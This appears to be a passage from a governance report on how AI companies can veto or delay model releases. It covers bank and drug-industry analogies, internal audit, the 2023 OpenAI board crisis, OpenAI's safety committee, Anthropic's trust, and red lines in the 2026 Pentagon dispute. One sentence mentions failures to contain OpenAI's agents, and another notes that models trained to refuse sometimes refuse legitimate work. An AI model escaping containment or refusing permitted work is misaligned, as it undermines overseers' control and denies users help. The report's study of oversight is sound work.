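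Drug manufacturers must accept a stronger check. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (21 CFR 211.22) requires them to have a quality control unit with "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, packaging and finished products. The unit can also review production records to check that staff have fully investigated any errors. It must have adequate laboratory facilities, and the company must put its duties in writing, according to LabCE's training course *Quality Control Unit*. US law treats a drug made in breach of the manufacturing rules as adulterated and bans its sale, so a production manager can't legally ship a rejected batch.

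For medicines, European Union law gives an individual the power to stop a release. Directive 2001/83/EC requires a manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person, who certifies that each batch was made and checked according to the law and the terms of the medicine's authorisation. Qualified Persons need specified degrees and practical experience, and authorities can suspend those who neglect their duties. If a manager presses a Qualified Person to certify a batch improperly, they can refuse on the grounds that signing could end their career.

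The table compares the three roles under these rules. "Not specified" means that the provisions described here don't settle the point.

| Power | US bank's chief risk officer | US medicines quality unit | EU Qualified Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Oversees monitoring and testing of risk controls | Reviews production records | Must establish that staff made and checked each batch properly |
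| Means to test | Not specified | Adequate laboratory facilities | Not specified |
| Sign-off before release | No express veto | Approves or rejects products | Certifies every batch |
| Halting work under way | Not specified | Can reject materials during production | Not specified |
| Route to the board | Reports directly to the risk committee | Not specified | Not specified |
| Job and pay | Pay must fit an objective assessment of risk | Not specified | Not specified |

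### Do these officers reduce risk?

AIG and Lehman both had chief risk officers, so appointing one is not enough. The officer's standing in the company may matter more. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli tested this in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) by scoring large US banks on how strong and independent their risk management was. The score included whether the risk officer was a senior executive and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it.

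Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had higher share returns and return on equity during the financial crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. This is the best evidence for giving an AI company's head of safety a direct line to the directors. But a cautious board may both choose a powerful risk officer and avoid bad loans for other reasons, in which case the officer deserves only part of the credit. The researchers also measured losses to banks and their shareholders, whereas an AI company could protect its own finances and still leave the public exposed to a biological or cyber attack.

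The effect of quality units at drug manufacturers is harder to isolate, because manufacturers also face government inspections and lawsuits. These units can fail, as in 2013, when the American subsidiary of Ranbaxy, an Indian drug maker, pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs and making false statements to US regulators. A veto depends on honest records, for AI model tests as well as for drugs.

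### What transfers to AI

A quality unit's veto works partly because the unit applies a standard set in advance. When a company applies to sell a new medicine, the regulator approves a specification, for example that each tablet must contain between 95% and 105% of the stated dose. If a batch comes out at 93%, the unit can reject it without debating whether the medicine's benefits justify its risks, because the regulator has already decided that.

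A new AI model is more like a new medicine than a new batch of an existing one. Its abilities differ from those of earlier models, and in most cases no regulator has approved a specification for it. The company's own thresholds also leave a lot to judgement. An AI company that copied the quality unit and let its safety team decide whether a model is "safe" would be giving the team a decision that a medicines manufacturer leaves to the regulator.

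Parts of a release resemble a batch check. Staff can check whether all the required tests ran, whether customers will get the version the testers examined, and whether the monitoring software is on. A company can set a number in advance, such as the share of attack requests that a filter must block. The safety team could have an absolute veto on these points, since anyone can check whether it used the veto correctly.

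For the remaining judgements, such as whether a model's odd behaviour in tests would matter in real use, the bank model fits better. The head of safety could delay the release for a fixed time and take the disagreement to the board. This also gives companies a reason to agree numerical standards early, so that they have less to argue about in the week of the launch. Companies shouldn't set a number for everything, though, because a precise test for the wrong danger can be worse than an honest judgement.

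### Three lines of defence

Banks usually place their risk officers within a system called the three lines of defence. The first line is the people who run the business and take its risks. The second is risk and compliance staff, who advise the first line and challenge its decisions. The third is internal auditors, who check the work of both and report to the board.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022), by Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes who would do these jobs at an AI company. The first line, from the leaders of individual research projects up to the chief technology officer or chief scientist, is responsible for managing the risks of what it builds. The second line contains the risk management team, under a chief risk officer, and the legal and compliance team. The third line is an internal audit team whose head answers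 to the board.

The safety team does not fit neatly into any of these lines. Schuett thinks companies should arguably avoid giving second-line duties to technical safety, ethics and policy teams, because their members rarely see managing risk as their responsibility. Safety researchers also often build the safeguards, so they would be judging their own work if they decided whether those safeguards are good enough. A company could split the team so that one group trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and another decides whether it refuses often enough.

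Critics of the three lines model say that nobody is really in charge of a risk when several groups share responsibility for it. Second-line staff may also lack the expertise to challenge the people they monitor, or may see only what those people choose to show them. Schuett accepts these weaknesses but thinks companies can fix them by applying the model well.

He found no high-quality studies showing whether the three lines model reduces risk. The model is popular, with 75% of internal auditors in a 2015 survey saying their organisation used it. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. In a study of 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. But perceptions are weaker evidence than accident counts, particularly in an industry trying to prevent disasters that have never happened.

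### The case for internal audit

Part-time directors depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. An internal auditor gives the board a second opinion. If the risk officer reports that a model passed its cyber tests, the head of audit can tell the directors that the method behind those tests is flawed. Schuett argues that auditors could also check whether a company is following its safety framework in substance. Staff know that a pause would be expensive, so they may complete every step in the framework without asking whether the safeguards work.

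Auditors would slow things down, and senior managers might find informal ways to influence them. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. Schuett thinks the benefits outweigh these problems. In 2023, he knew of no frontier AI developer with an internal audit team.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that companies commissioned outside tests of particular models, but it found little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. The roughly annual outside review in Anthropic's policy fills part of that gap.

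Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developers were releasing major models about every 110 days. At that rate, an auditor who visits once a year would miss most launches. The researchers suggest auditing different things at different intervals. They expect checks on who makes decisions to stay valid longest, because governance structures rarely change. That may be too optimistic for AI companies. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, so an auditor who began in February could have ended up checking rules that no longer applied.

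An internal auditor can't stop a release. An auditor helps a safety team mainly by independently confirming to the board that the team had too little time, or that management left the team's warning out of a summary.

### What experts thought in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts on what AI companies should do. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. About half of the respondents worked at companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Most of the others came from universities and civil society.

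Respondents rated 50 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or answered "I don't know". Some statements were optional, so the number of answers varies.

| AI companies should have or do the following | Somewhat or strongly agreed | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Commission outside audits of models | 98.0% | 51 |
| Have an internal audit team, independent of senior management, that reports directly to the board | 86.3% | 51 |
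| Have at least two people make critical development and deployment decisions | 84.2% | 38 |
| Have a permanent board committee that oversees risk management | 81.1% | 37 |
| Have a chief risk officer, a senior executive responsible for risk management | 78.9% | 38 |
| Adopt a company-wide risk management framework | 56.9% | 51 |

The lower figures mostly reflect uncertainty. Only one of the 38 people who answered the question about a chief risk officer disagreed, while four didn't know. A quarter of respondents had no opinion on risk management frameworks, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that many didn't know what the term meant.

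The survey offers only modest support for these posts. The researchers chose the participants, mostly for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, and did not ask them to explain their answers. Participants who agreed that a company should have a risk officer may also have had very different jobs in mind. None of the 50 statements was about whether a safety team or risk officer should be able to stop a release. One respondent came close, suggesting that companies should prevent any single person or group from deploying an advanced system that the company's own governance process had found potentially harmful.

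### Anthropic's reporting channel

A reporting channel helps employees who have no formal part in a decision but know that something has gone wrong. Anthropic staff can anonymously report a possible breach of the company's policy to an executive other than the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Anthropic commits to investigate promptly, correct any confirmed breach and record its findings.

The board's quarterly updates include reports that Anthropic could not substantiate. Six unproven complaints about rushed testing in a quarter would give directors a reason to ask questions, even though one alone may mean little. Anthropic also promises to protect people against retaliation for reporting, and not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that discourages current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

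The channel covers only breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks that the chief executive and the RSO followed every step and still approved a dangerous model may have nothing to report. A complaint about the RSO must reach a director, but there is no equivalent rule for complaints about the chief executive, and the alternative executive may well report to the chief executive. A complaint also doesn't pause a launch. If an engineer reports on Monday that staff skipped a test, Anthropic can meet its duty to investigate promptly and still release the model on Thursday, before the investigation ends. A temporary halt for credible reports would close that gap. Some laws also protect whistleblowers, but an employee worried about a launch days away needs a quick response inside the company.

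### Would a veto make safety staff too cautious?

A safety officer could delay releases too much, because the officer may be publicly blamed for approving a harmful model but can always defend blocking a harmless one by saying it might have been dangerous. Delays can also hurt people outside the company. If a model can find software flaws, for example, delaying it deprives a hospital of help repairing its systems before a criminal gets in.

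The chief executive usually has the opposite incentive, so requiring both signatures corrects for one person's eagerness to launch. It also makes delays more likely, because either person can hold up a release. That is reasonable when the potential harm is severe and irreversible, but hard to justify for a minor fault such as occasional rudeness. The company should therefore limit the veto to the dangers in its safety framework and make it expire after, for example, two weeks unless the board's safety committee extends it. The officer should also have to specify what evidence would settle the matter, so that engineers can produce it in that time.

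There is little evidence yet of overuse of the power to delay releases. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had formally requested only two delays by May 2026. Outsiders don't know which models it delayed, so they can't tell whether it was too cautious or too lenient.

A veto could also make other teams careless. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier warn that if teams rely on an ethics board to find dangers, they may assess risks less thoroughly themselves, which is especially harmful if the board has time only for a quick check. They think companies can reduce the problem with clear expectations and suitable incentives.

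The product team could write the first version of the safety argument, and the safety officer could send back an incomplete one without testing the model. The delay would then count against the product team. A company could also record who missed a danger that the safety team later found, and consider that record when deciding promotions.

Colleagues may also become less open with a safety team that can block their work. An engineer who once mentioned a worrying result over lunch might keep quiet if it could delay the project by a month. The team would then have more formal power but less information. Direct access to test results helps, because the team no longer depends on engineers to volunteer them, but it won't reveal a hunch that nobody has written down. A safety team that often helps engineers fix problems and launch on time is more likely to hear about those hunches.

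## Can the board overrule the chief executive?

A board can overrule its chief executive by blocking a particular decision, such as a launch, or by dismissing the chief executive. Even a lawful dismissal may not last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within five days.

Blocking a launch changes little else at the company. The chief executive keeps the job, customers keep using the existing models, and the directors can lift the block two weeks later. Dismissing the chief executive is more disruptive. The board needs a successor at once, and it can't order employees to stay and work for that person, or investors and suppliers to keep providing money and computing power.

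If a chief executive released a model that the board had told the company to hold, the board's only remedy would be dismissal. Employees and investors could easily understand that reason, whereas OpenAI's directors had no such simple reason when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

### What OpenAI's board did

In 2023 a nonprofit with six directors controlled OpenAI's business. A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive, and TIME noted that they had no legal duty to increase profits for shareholders. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

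On Friday 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair of the board, and he resigned from the company that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

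In May 2024, Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it. According to Toner, the directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, and Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't tell how well those processes worked.

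OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to review new uses of OpenAI's models. According to a 2025 account by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter and Altman's biographer, Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the safety board had approved three contentious features of GPT-4. Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

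Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India before its public release, without the joint board's approval. Nobody told OpenAI's directors. One of them learned of the test from an employee while leaving a six-hour board meeting. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, but later acknowledged to the New York Times that it had used an early version of the model.

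If the directors had known about the test, they could have asked for it to stop without anyone having to lose a job. By November 2023 the test was a year old, and the directors had concluded that they couldn't oversee a chief executive whose statements they couldn't trust. They were not trying to stop a particular launch.

Two of Altman's senior colleagues strengthened that view. Sutskever sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He testified in 2025 that much of the memo's evidence came from Murati.

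### Why the dismissal failed

The directors expected Murati to keep the company running, but she and other senior managers pressed them to explain themselves or bring Altman back. On Sunday they replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group, and told OpenAI's staff that it had jobs for them too. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal a few days before.

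Many employees had a financial reason to sign, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. They may also have thought Altman was a good leader, and the directors had told them little that might change their minds.

The letter could have made the dismissal pointless. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computers. If Microsoft also hired the staff, OpenAI's directors would control a company with few employees while its former staff built similar models at Microsoft. According to the New York Times, Toner told OpenAI's executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission of benefiting humanity. That might be true if the dangerous work ended with the company, but the work would have continued at Microsoft, whose board answered to ordinary shareholders.

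On Tuesday night the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Altman did not get his board seat back immediately, and he accepted an investigation.

It might have helped if the directors had commissioned an inquiry, found a successor willing to defend the decision and written down their reasons. Toner said they kept their plans secret because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board if he had suspected anything. The need for secrecy explains the lack of warning on Friday morning, but not why the directors still had no convincing account to give their staff on Saturday.

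### Altman's side and the law firm's review

In a January 2025 blog post, *Reflections*, Altman called the crisis "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He complained that the board had dismissed him by surprise on a video call. He had earlier told reporters that he should have shown more grace and care in a dispute with Toner, one of the directors. Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, and she says Altman then tried to get her off the board.

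Taylor and Summers defended Altman in The Economist in May 2024, writing that they had found him highly forthcoming over six months of almost daily contact with the company. They also pointed out that ChatGPT had launched as a research project, using a model that had already been available for months. This makes it easier to see why Altman might not have thought the launch needed the board's attention, but it doesn't address the complaint about safety reviews.

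The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

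This finding and Toner's account can both be true, because a director can lose trust in a chief executive who gives wrong answers about safety reviews without believing that any current product is dangerous. But the summary left unclear whether Altman had misled the board about those reviews, and OpenAI did not publish the full report. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the investigation, had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back. Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that May that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

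### A committee that can delay a launch

OpenAI's current arrangements let directors stop a release without starting another fight over the chief executive's job. But when the board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, it at first asked only for recommendations to the full board, starting with a review of safety processes within 90 days (OpenAI, 2024). The committee's four directors were Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman (a former general counsel of Sony) and Altman. Fortune (2024) suggested that Altman's membership could attract scrutiny after Jan Leike's public criticism of the company.

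Altman was off the committee by September. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described a new, independent committee chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed on it, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had joined in June. Along with the full board, the committee would have the power to delay launches. Company leaders would brief it on the tests for major releases, and it would receive regular reports on models after release.

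On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its own board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works to keep AI systems in line with human interests. He had warned that the industry, including OpenAI, was not reducing the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. The Foundation confirmed that Kolter was still the chair but did not mention the other three members from 2024, so it is unclear whether they still serve.

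Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but according to the Foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He can vote in the SSC to delay a model, but as an observer he cannot vote on whether the company should dismiss Altman.

Little is known about how the SSC uses its power. It requested the two delays that Kolter disclosed in court, and it reviewed the launch criteria and test results for o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024. If Altman resisted a delay, the committee would need the Foundation's support. The Foundation controls the company and can replace its directors, and the new directors could then dismiss him. Taylor chairs both boards, so the Foundation might have to oppose its own chair to enforce a block that the company's directors disliked.

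### Anthropic's trust, founders and employees

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answers to a board that two groups elect. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects the majority through a single Class T share. The seven co-founders control the election of the rest through a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general vote, according to Anthropic's share-sale filing of 26 October 2026.

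The company completed the sale the following month, and trading began on 19 November, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde*, a Turkish news report. The company had planned to issue the Class F share immediately before completing the sale.

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can direct it, but Amodei can't do so alone, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts the public's share of the general vote at 49.9%, but that includes the founders' ordinary shares, each founder's being worth about 1.6% of the total vote according to its figures from the prospectus. If all seven vote together, their ordinary shares and the Class F share give them about 61%, leaving outside investors and other employees with about 39%.

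The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. An Anthropic spokesperson said so in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in December 2023, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reached the same conclusion from the 2026 filing. The trustees would have to elect directors willing to dismiss him.

Overruling the chief executive may be harder than it appears, despite the trust's majority. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three of the seven directors and shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. The Standard reported that Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board, is on the committee, and that Anthropic can allow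 this because Nasdaq exempts companies under a single body's control from its usual rule that the committee be independent.

Suppose the trustees want to remove Amodei for releasing a model against their advice. They can replace their three directors with people who agree, but they need four of the seven votes. Amodei stays if the seventh director supports him, and the trustees can't replace that director without the nominating committee's consent, a decision in which Amodei's sister would have a say.

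| Who | Who could remove them | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | A majority of the board | The trust needs at least one director it can't choose alone |
| Three of the trust's directors | The trust | Founders and employees may be able to overrule it |
| Seventh director | The trust, if the nominating committee consents | The founders' expected control of the committee |
| Three directors elected by shareholders | In practice, any four founders who agree to vote them out | Outside investors have too few votes to do it themselves |

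If Amodei holds one of the board seats that shareholders elect, four of his co-founders could also vote him off the board, but he would remain chief executive until the directors dismissed him.

### When founders and employees can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on limited matters but no right to profits. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these votes as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. So an override probably needs at least four founders to direct the Class F share and enough employees to win the Class E vote.

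Neither account gives the share of employees needed or lists the decisions this covers. The founders and staff may be able to change the trust's power to elect directors, or they may only be able to approve something like a merger that the trust opposed. If they could change that power, the trust's majority on the board would last only as long as they accepted it.

The trust has never been completely secure against shareholders. According to Anthropic's original 2023 account, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a failsafe in case the experimental structure went wrong. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, raised the concern that investors such as Amazon and Google could use it to overrule the trustees. Fortune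 (2026) reported a similar criticism from a Harvard Law paper in June, more than five months before Anthropic's shares began trading.

Since the listing, outside investors can't win an ordinary shareholder vote, let alone a supermajority, unless founders join them. The founders and employees are therefore now the groups most likely to threaten the trust. They may care more about safety than a cloud-computing company with a large investment does. But they also run the business the trust is supposed to check, and employees with ordinary shares lose money if a delay lowers the share price.

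OpenAI's employees had no formal vote in 2023, but they overruled the board by threatening to leave. They had little chance to hear both sides during five days of rumours and an open letter. Anthropic's Class E shares give staff a formal say in some disputes, which could be an improvement if it makes them hear both sides before choosing.

The founders' power is formally temporary. Business Standard reported that it would last as long as three of the seven founders kept a minimum number of shares. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to The Standard. This would make it harder for an outsider who gained control of the votes to replace the whole board quickly.

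### Could Anthropic repeat OpenAI's crisis?

Anthropic's general counsel told investors in 2023 that the board couldn't overrule the chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that the board had that power, although she said stability was a key aim of the design.

Hadfield's answer seems more convincing now that the trust elects most of the board. Amodei's co-founders run much of the company. Tom Brown heads computing, Jared Kaplan heads science, Chris Olah heads research into how models work internally, and Sam McCandlish is chief architect. If the board dismissed Amodei and they left with him, Anthropic would lose many of the people who know whether its models are safe. The seven co-founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI in 2020, The Straits Times reported, so the directors would have to take seriously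 the possibility that they would leave together.

The trust can also influence the company without dismissing anyone. Trustees advise the board and management on critical decisions, according to Anthropic's announcement that former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke had joined them. Anthropic also gave the trustees a right to advance notice of certain major board actions when it set up the trust, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained. Trustees who dislike a launch can therefore raise it with the directors they elected, who can tell the company to wait. Anthropic's safety policy requires the board's approval only when a risk report relies heavily on what rivals are doing, but a board can instruct its chief executive in other cases too.

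### Founder control at Meta and SpaceX

The boards of Meta and SpaceX are less independent of their chief executives. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of Meta's votes through shares that carry extra voting rights, according to the investment platform Webull. SpaceX owns xAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Elon Musk has significant voting power at SpaceX through two classes of shares, and The Straits Times reported that the company's stock-market listing concentrated power in his hands.

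Meta's directors could lawfully dismiss Zuckerberg or tell him to hold back a model. But he has enough shareholder votes to replace them with people who would reverse the decision, so they mainly have to persuade him. They may succeed, because if several directors resigned publicly, they would embarrass the company and might alert regulators.

Secure control also lets a founder be cautious. If Zuckerberg delayed a model for six months, angry investors could sell their shares but couldn't vote him out. But neither they nor the board could stop him if he released a model his safety staff thought dangerous. Anthropic's founders face more formal checks. Amodei needs three allies to direct the Class F share, and the founders alone can't elect most of the board.

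### Can part-time directors know enough?

A director with another full-time job can't read every test result, and most directors wouldn't know which results to distrust. Management chooses much of what they see. OpenAI's directors learned about the India test by chance, in a conversation in a corridor, and until then a power to delay releases would have been no use to them.

Technical expertise helps with part of this problem. Kolter and Christiano can ask whether testers gave a model enough time to complete a hacking task, and they will probably notice an evasive answer. But experts still need somebody to tell them when something has gone wrong. The SSC may not have heard about the failures to contain OpenAI's agents in June 2026, in which case Kolter's knowledge of machine learning could not have helped.

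Experts may also have other commitments. Christiano was still a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Foundation said he would stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government job. This deals with the conflict of interest but doesn't give him more time for the SSC.

Direct access to safety staff would give directors a source of information other than the chief executive. OpenAI promised in 2024 that the SSC would have regular contact with representatives of its safety and security teams. How much directors learn from these meetings depends on who chooses the representatives and whether a manager attends. A director could ask to meet privately with the person who ran a particular test. Employees might still be reluctant to criticise an executive who controls their pay, so directors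 shouldn't rely on these conversations alone.

US law already lets one board committee, the audit committee, get help that management doesn't control. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made the audit committees of listed companies responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the outside auditor, who reports directly to them. The committees can also hire their own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense.

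An AI company could give its safety committee similar rights. Three or four technical staff who worked only for the committee could attend research meetings, read the original test logs and tell directors which questions to ask. They couldn't repeat all the company's tests, and after a year or two away from research they might start to fall behind. The committee could limit this by hiring researchers for fixed terms. It should also decide their pay, since a chief executive who set their bonuses could influence what they told the directors.

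Outside evaluators could test models that the committee's staff had doubts about. Anthropic has already given some evaluators access similar to an employee's. But if evaluators send their findings only to management, the directors may see a summary that leaves out the worst result. The committee should receive the original report at the same time as the chief executive. It should also choose the evaluators, because those chosen by management might soften their criticism to keep the company's business.

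These changes would cost little compared with a training run, and they would help directors most before a launch. A committee can justify a two-week delay if it knows that the tests left a serious question open and that two more weeks could answer it, without proving that the model is dangerous. Dismissing a chief executive requires much stronger evidence, and the directors would have to be ready to explain it to the staff the same day.

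## Who can set a red line, and who can move it?

A red line is something a company says it will not do or permit, whatever the commercial benefit. In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic refused to give up two red lines in a dispute with the Pentagon. That same week, it dropped its safety policy's commitment to pause development if it couldn't make its models safe enough. A chief executive can set a red line with an announcement, but how long it lasts depends on who can move it.

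### What gives a red line force

A company whose model reaches a capability threshold can usually still go ahead once it has strong enough safeguards. A red line applies however strong the safeguards are. For example, if a company has ruled out helping a government watch its whole population, a better filter doesn't make the work acceptable.

A red line's wording has to be clear enough to settle cases nobody foresaw. Suppose a company forbids "mass surveillance", and an agency asks the company's model to trace the movements of two million people, using location records the agency bought legally from advertisers. The agency says analysing its own records isn't surveillance. If the company hasn't defined the term, it will have to define it while a large customer waits.

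Someone also needs the authority to refuse, and colleagues need to know who that is. A sales manager who doesn't know will probably ask whoever is most likely to say yes.

A contract lets the company withdraw its service from a customer who crosses a red line, but the company may never learn of the violation, especially if the customer runs the model on a classified network. Training the model to refuse works even if nobody reports a violation, although the model will sometimes refuse legitimate work. The company also needs to check new contracts against its red lines before signing them, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does for that company's safety policy.

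The people under commercial pressure shouldn't be able to change a red line alone, because they might abandon it if a customer offers enough money.

### Anthropic's two limits

The US military began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This is Anthropic's own account, from a court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

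The Pentagon asked again in January 2026, according to the radio station WFMD. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is right, the two sides disagreed mainly about who had the right to rule out those uses.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly in a statement on 26 February. He wrote that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. He also warned that AI could combine scattered records, many of which the government can buy without a warrant, into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He did not rule out autonomous weapons permanently, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. Better models could therefore remove the reason for the limit on weapons, which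 makes it closer to a capability threshold than the limit on surveillance is.

Anthropic has not disclosed whether its board voted on the refusal, or who agreed to drop the other restrictions. The Responsible Scaling Policy focuses on catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to a separate Usage Policy, according to its introduction. Outsiders therefore can't infer from the board's role in amending the scaling policy who could have given up the two limits.

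On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries, and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

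The military still used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan blog post. As of September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

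Anthropic and the Pentagon still describe the limits differently. In November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, Freedom Bunker reported. Those limits are much broader than the two restrictions in Anthropic's petition. Perhaps Michael was describing the company's ordinary terms of service, while the petition described its final offer.

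### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The contract allowed the military to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes on classified networks. OpenAI said the contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons.

The wording OpenAI published was narrower than that summary. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI said the Pentagon couldn't weaken this limit by changing its policy later, because the contract referred to those rules as they stood when the contract was signed. After critics questioned the surveillance terms, OpenAI announced an amendment that explicitly prohibited intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

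OpenAI also said it would run the models on its own cloud systems and keep control of their safeguards. This left it some technical means of enforcing its limits, although it had accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused. Axios reported that xAI had accepted a similar standard for classified work a few days earlier.

A red line that bans only illegal uses is easier for a government to accept, but it adds little protection where the law is permissive. If an agency may legally buy location records on millions of people, a ban on unlawful surveillance won't stop it from analysing those records.

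### What the courts have decided

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

| Law | Court | Latest ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal district court, San Francisco | August 2026 | Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, Washington | 25 September 2026 | The judges upheld the designation by 2 to 1 |

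Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. She found that officials wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising them, and had no basis they could state for believing it would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her ruling protects a company that argues publicly for its limits, but doesn't oblige the Pentagon to buy its products.

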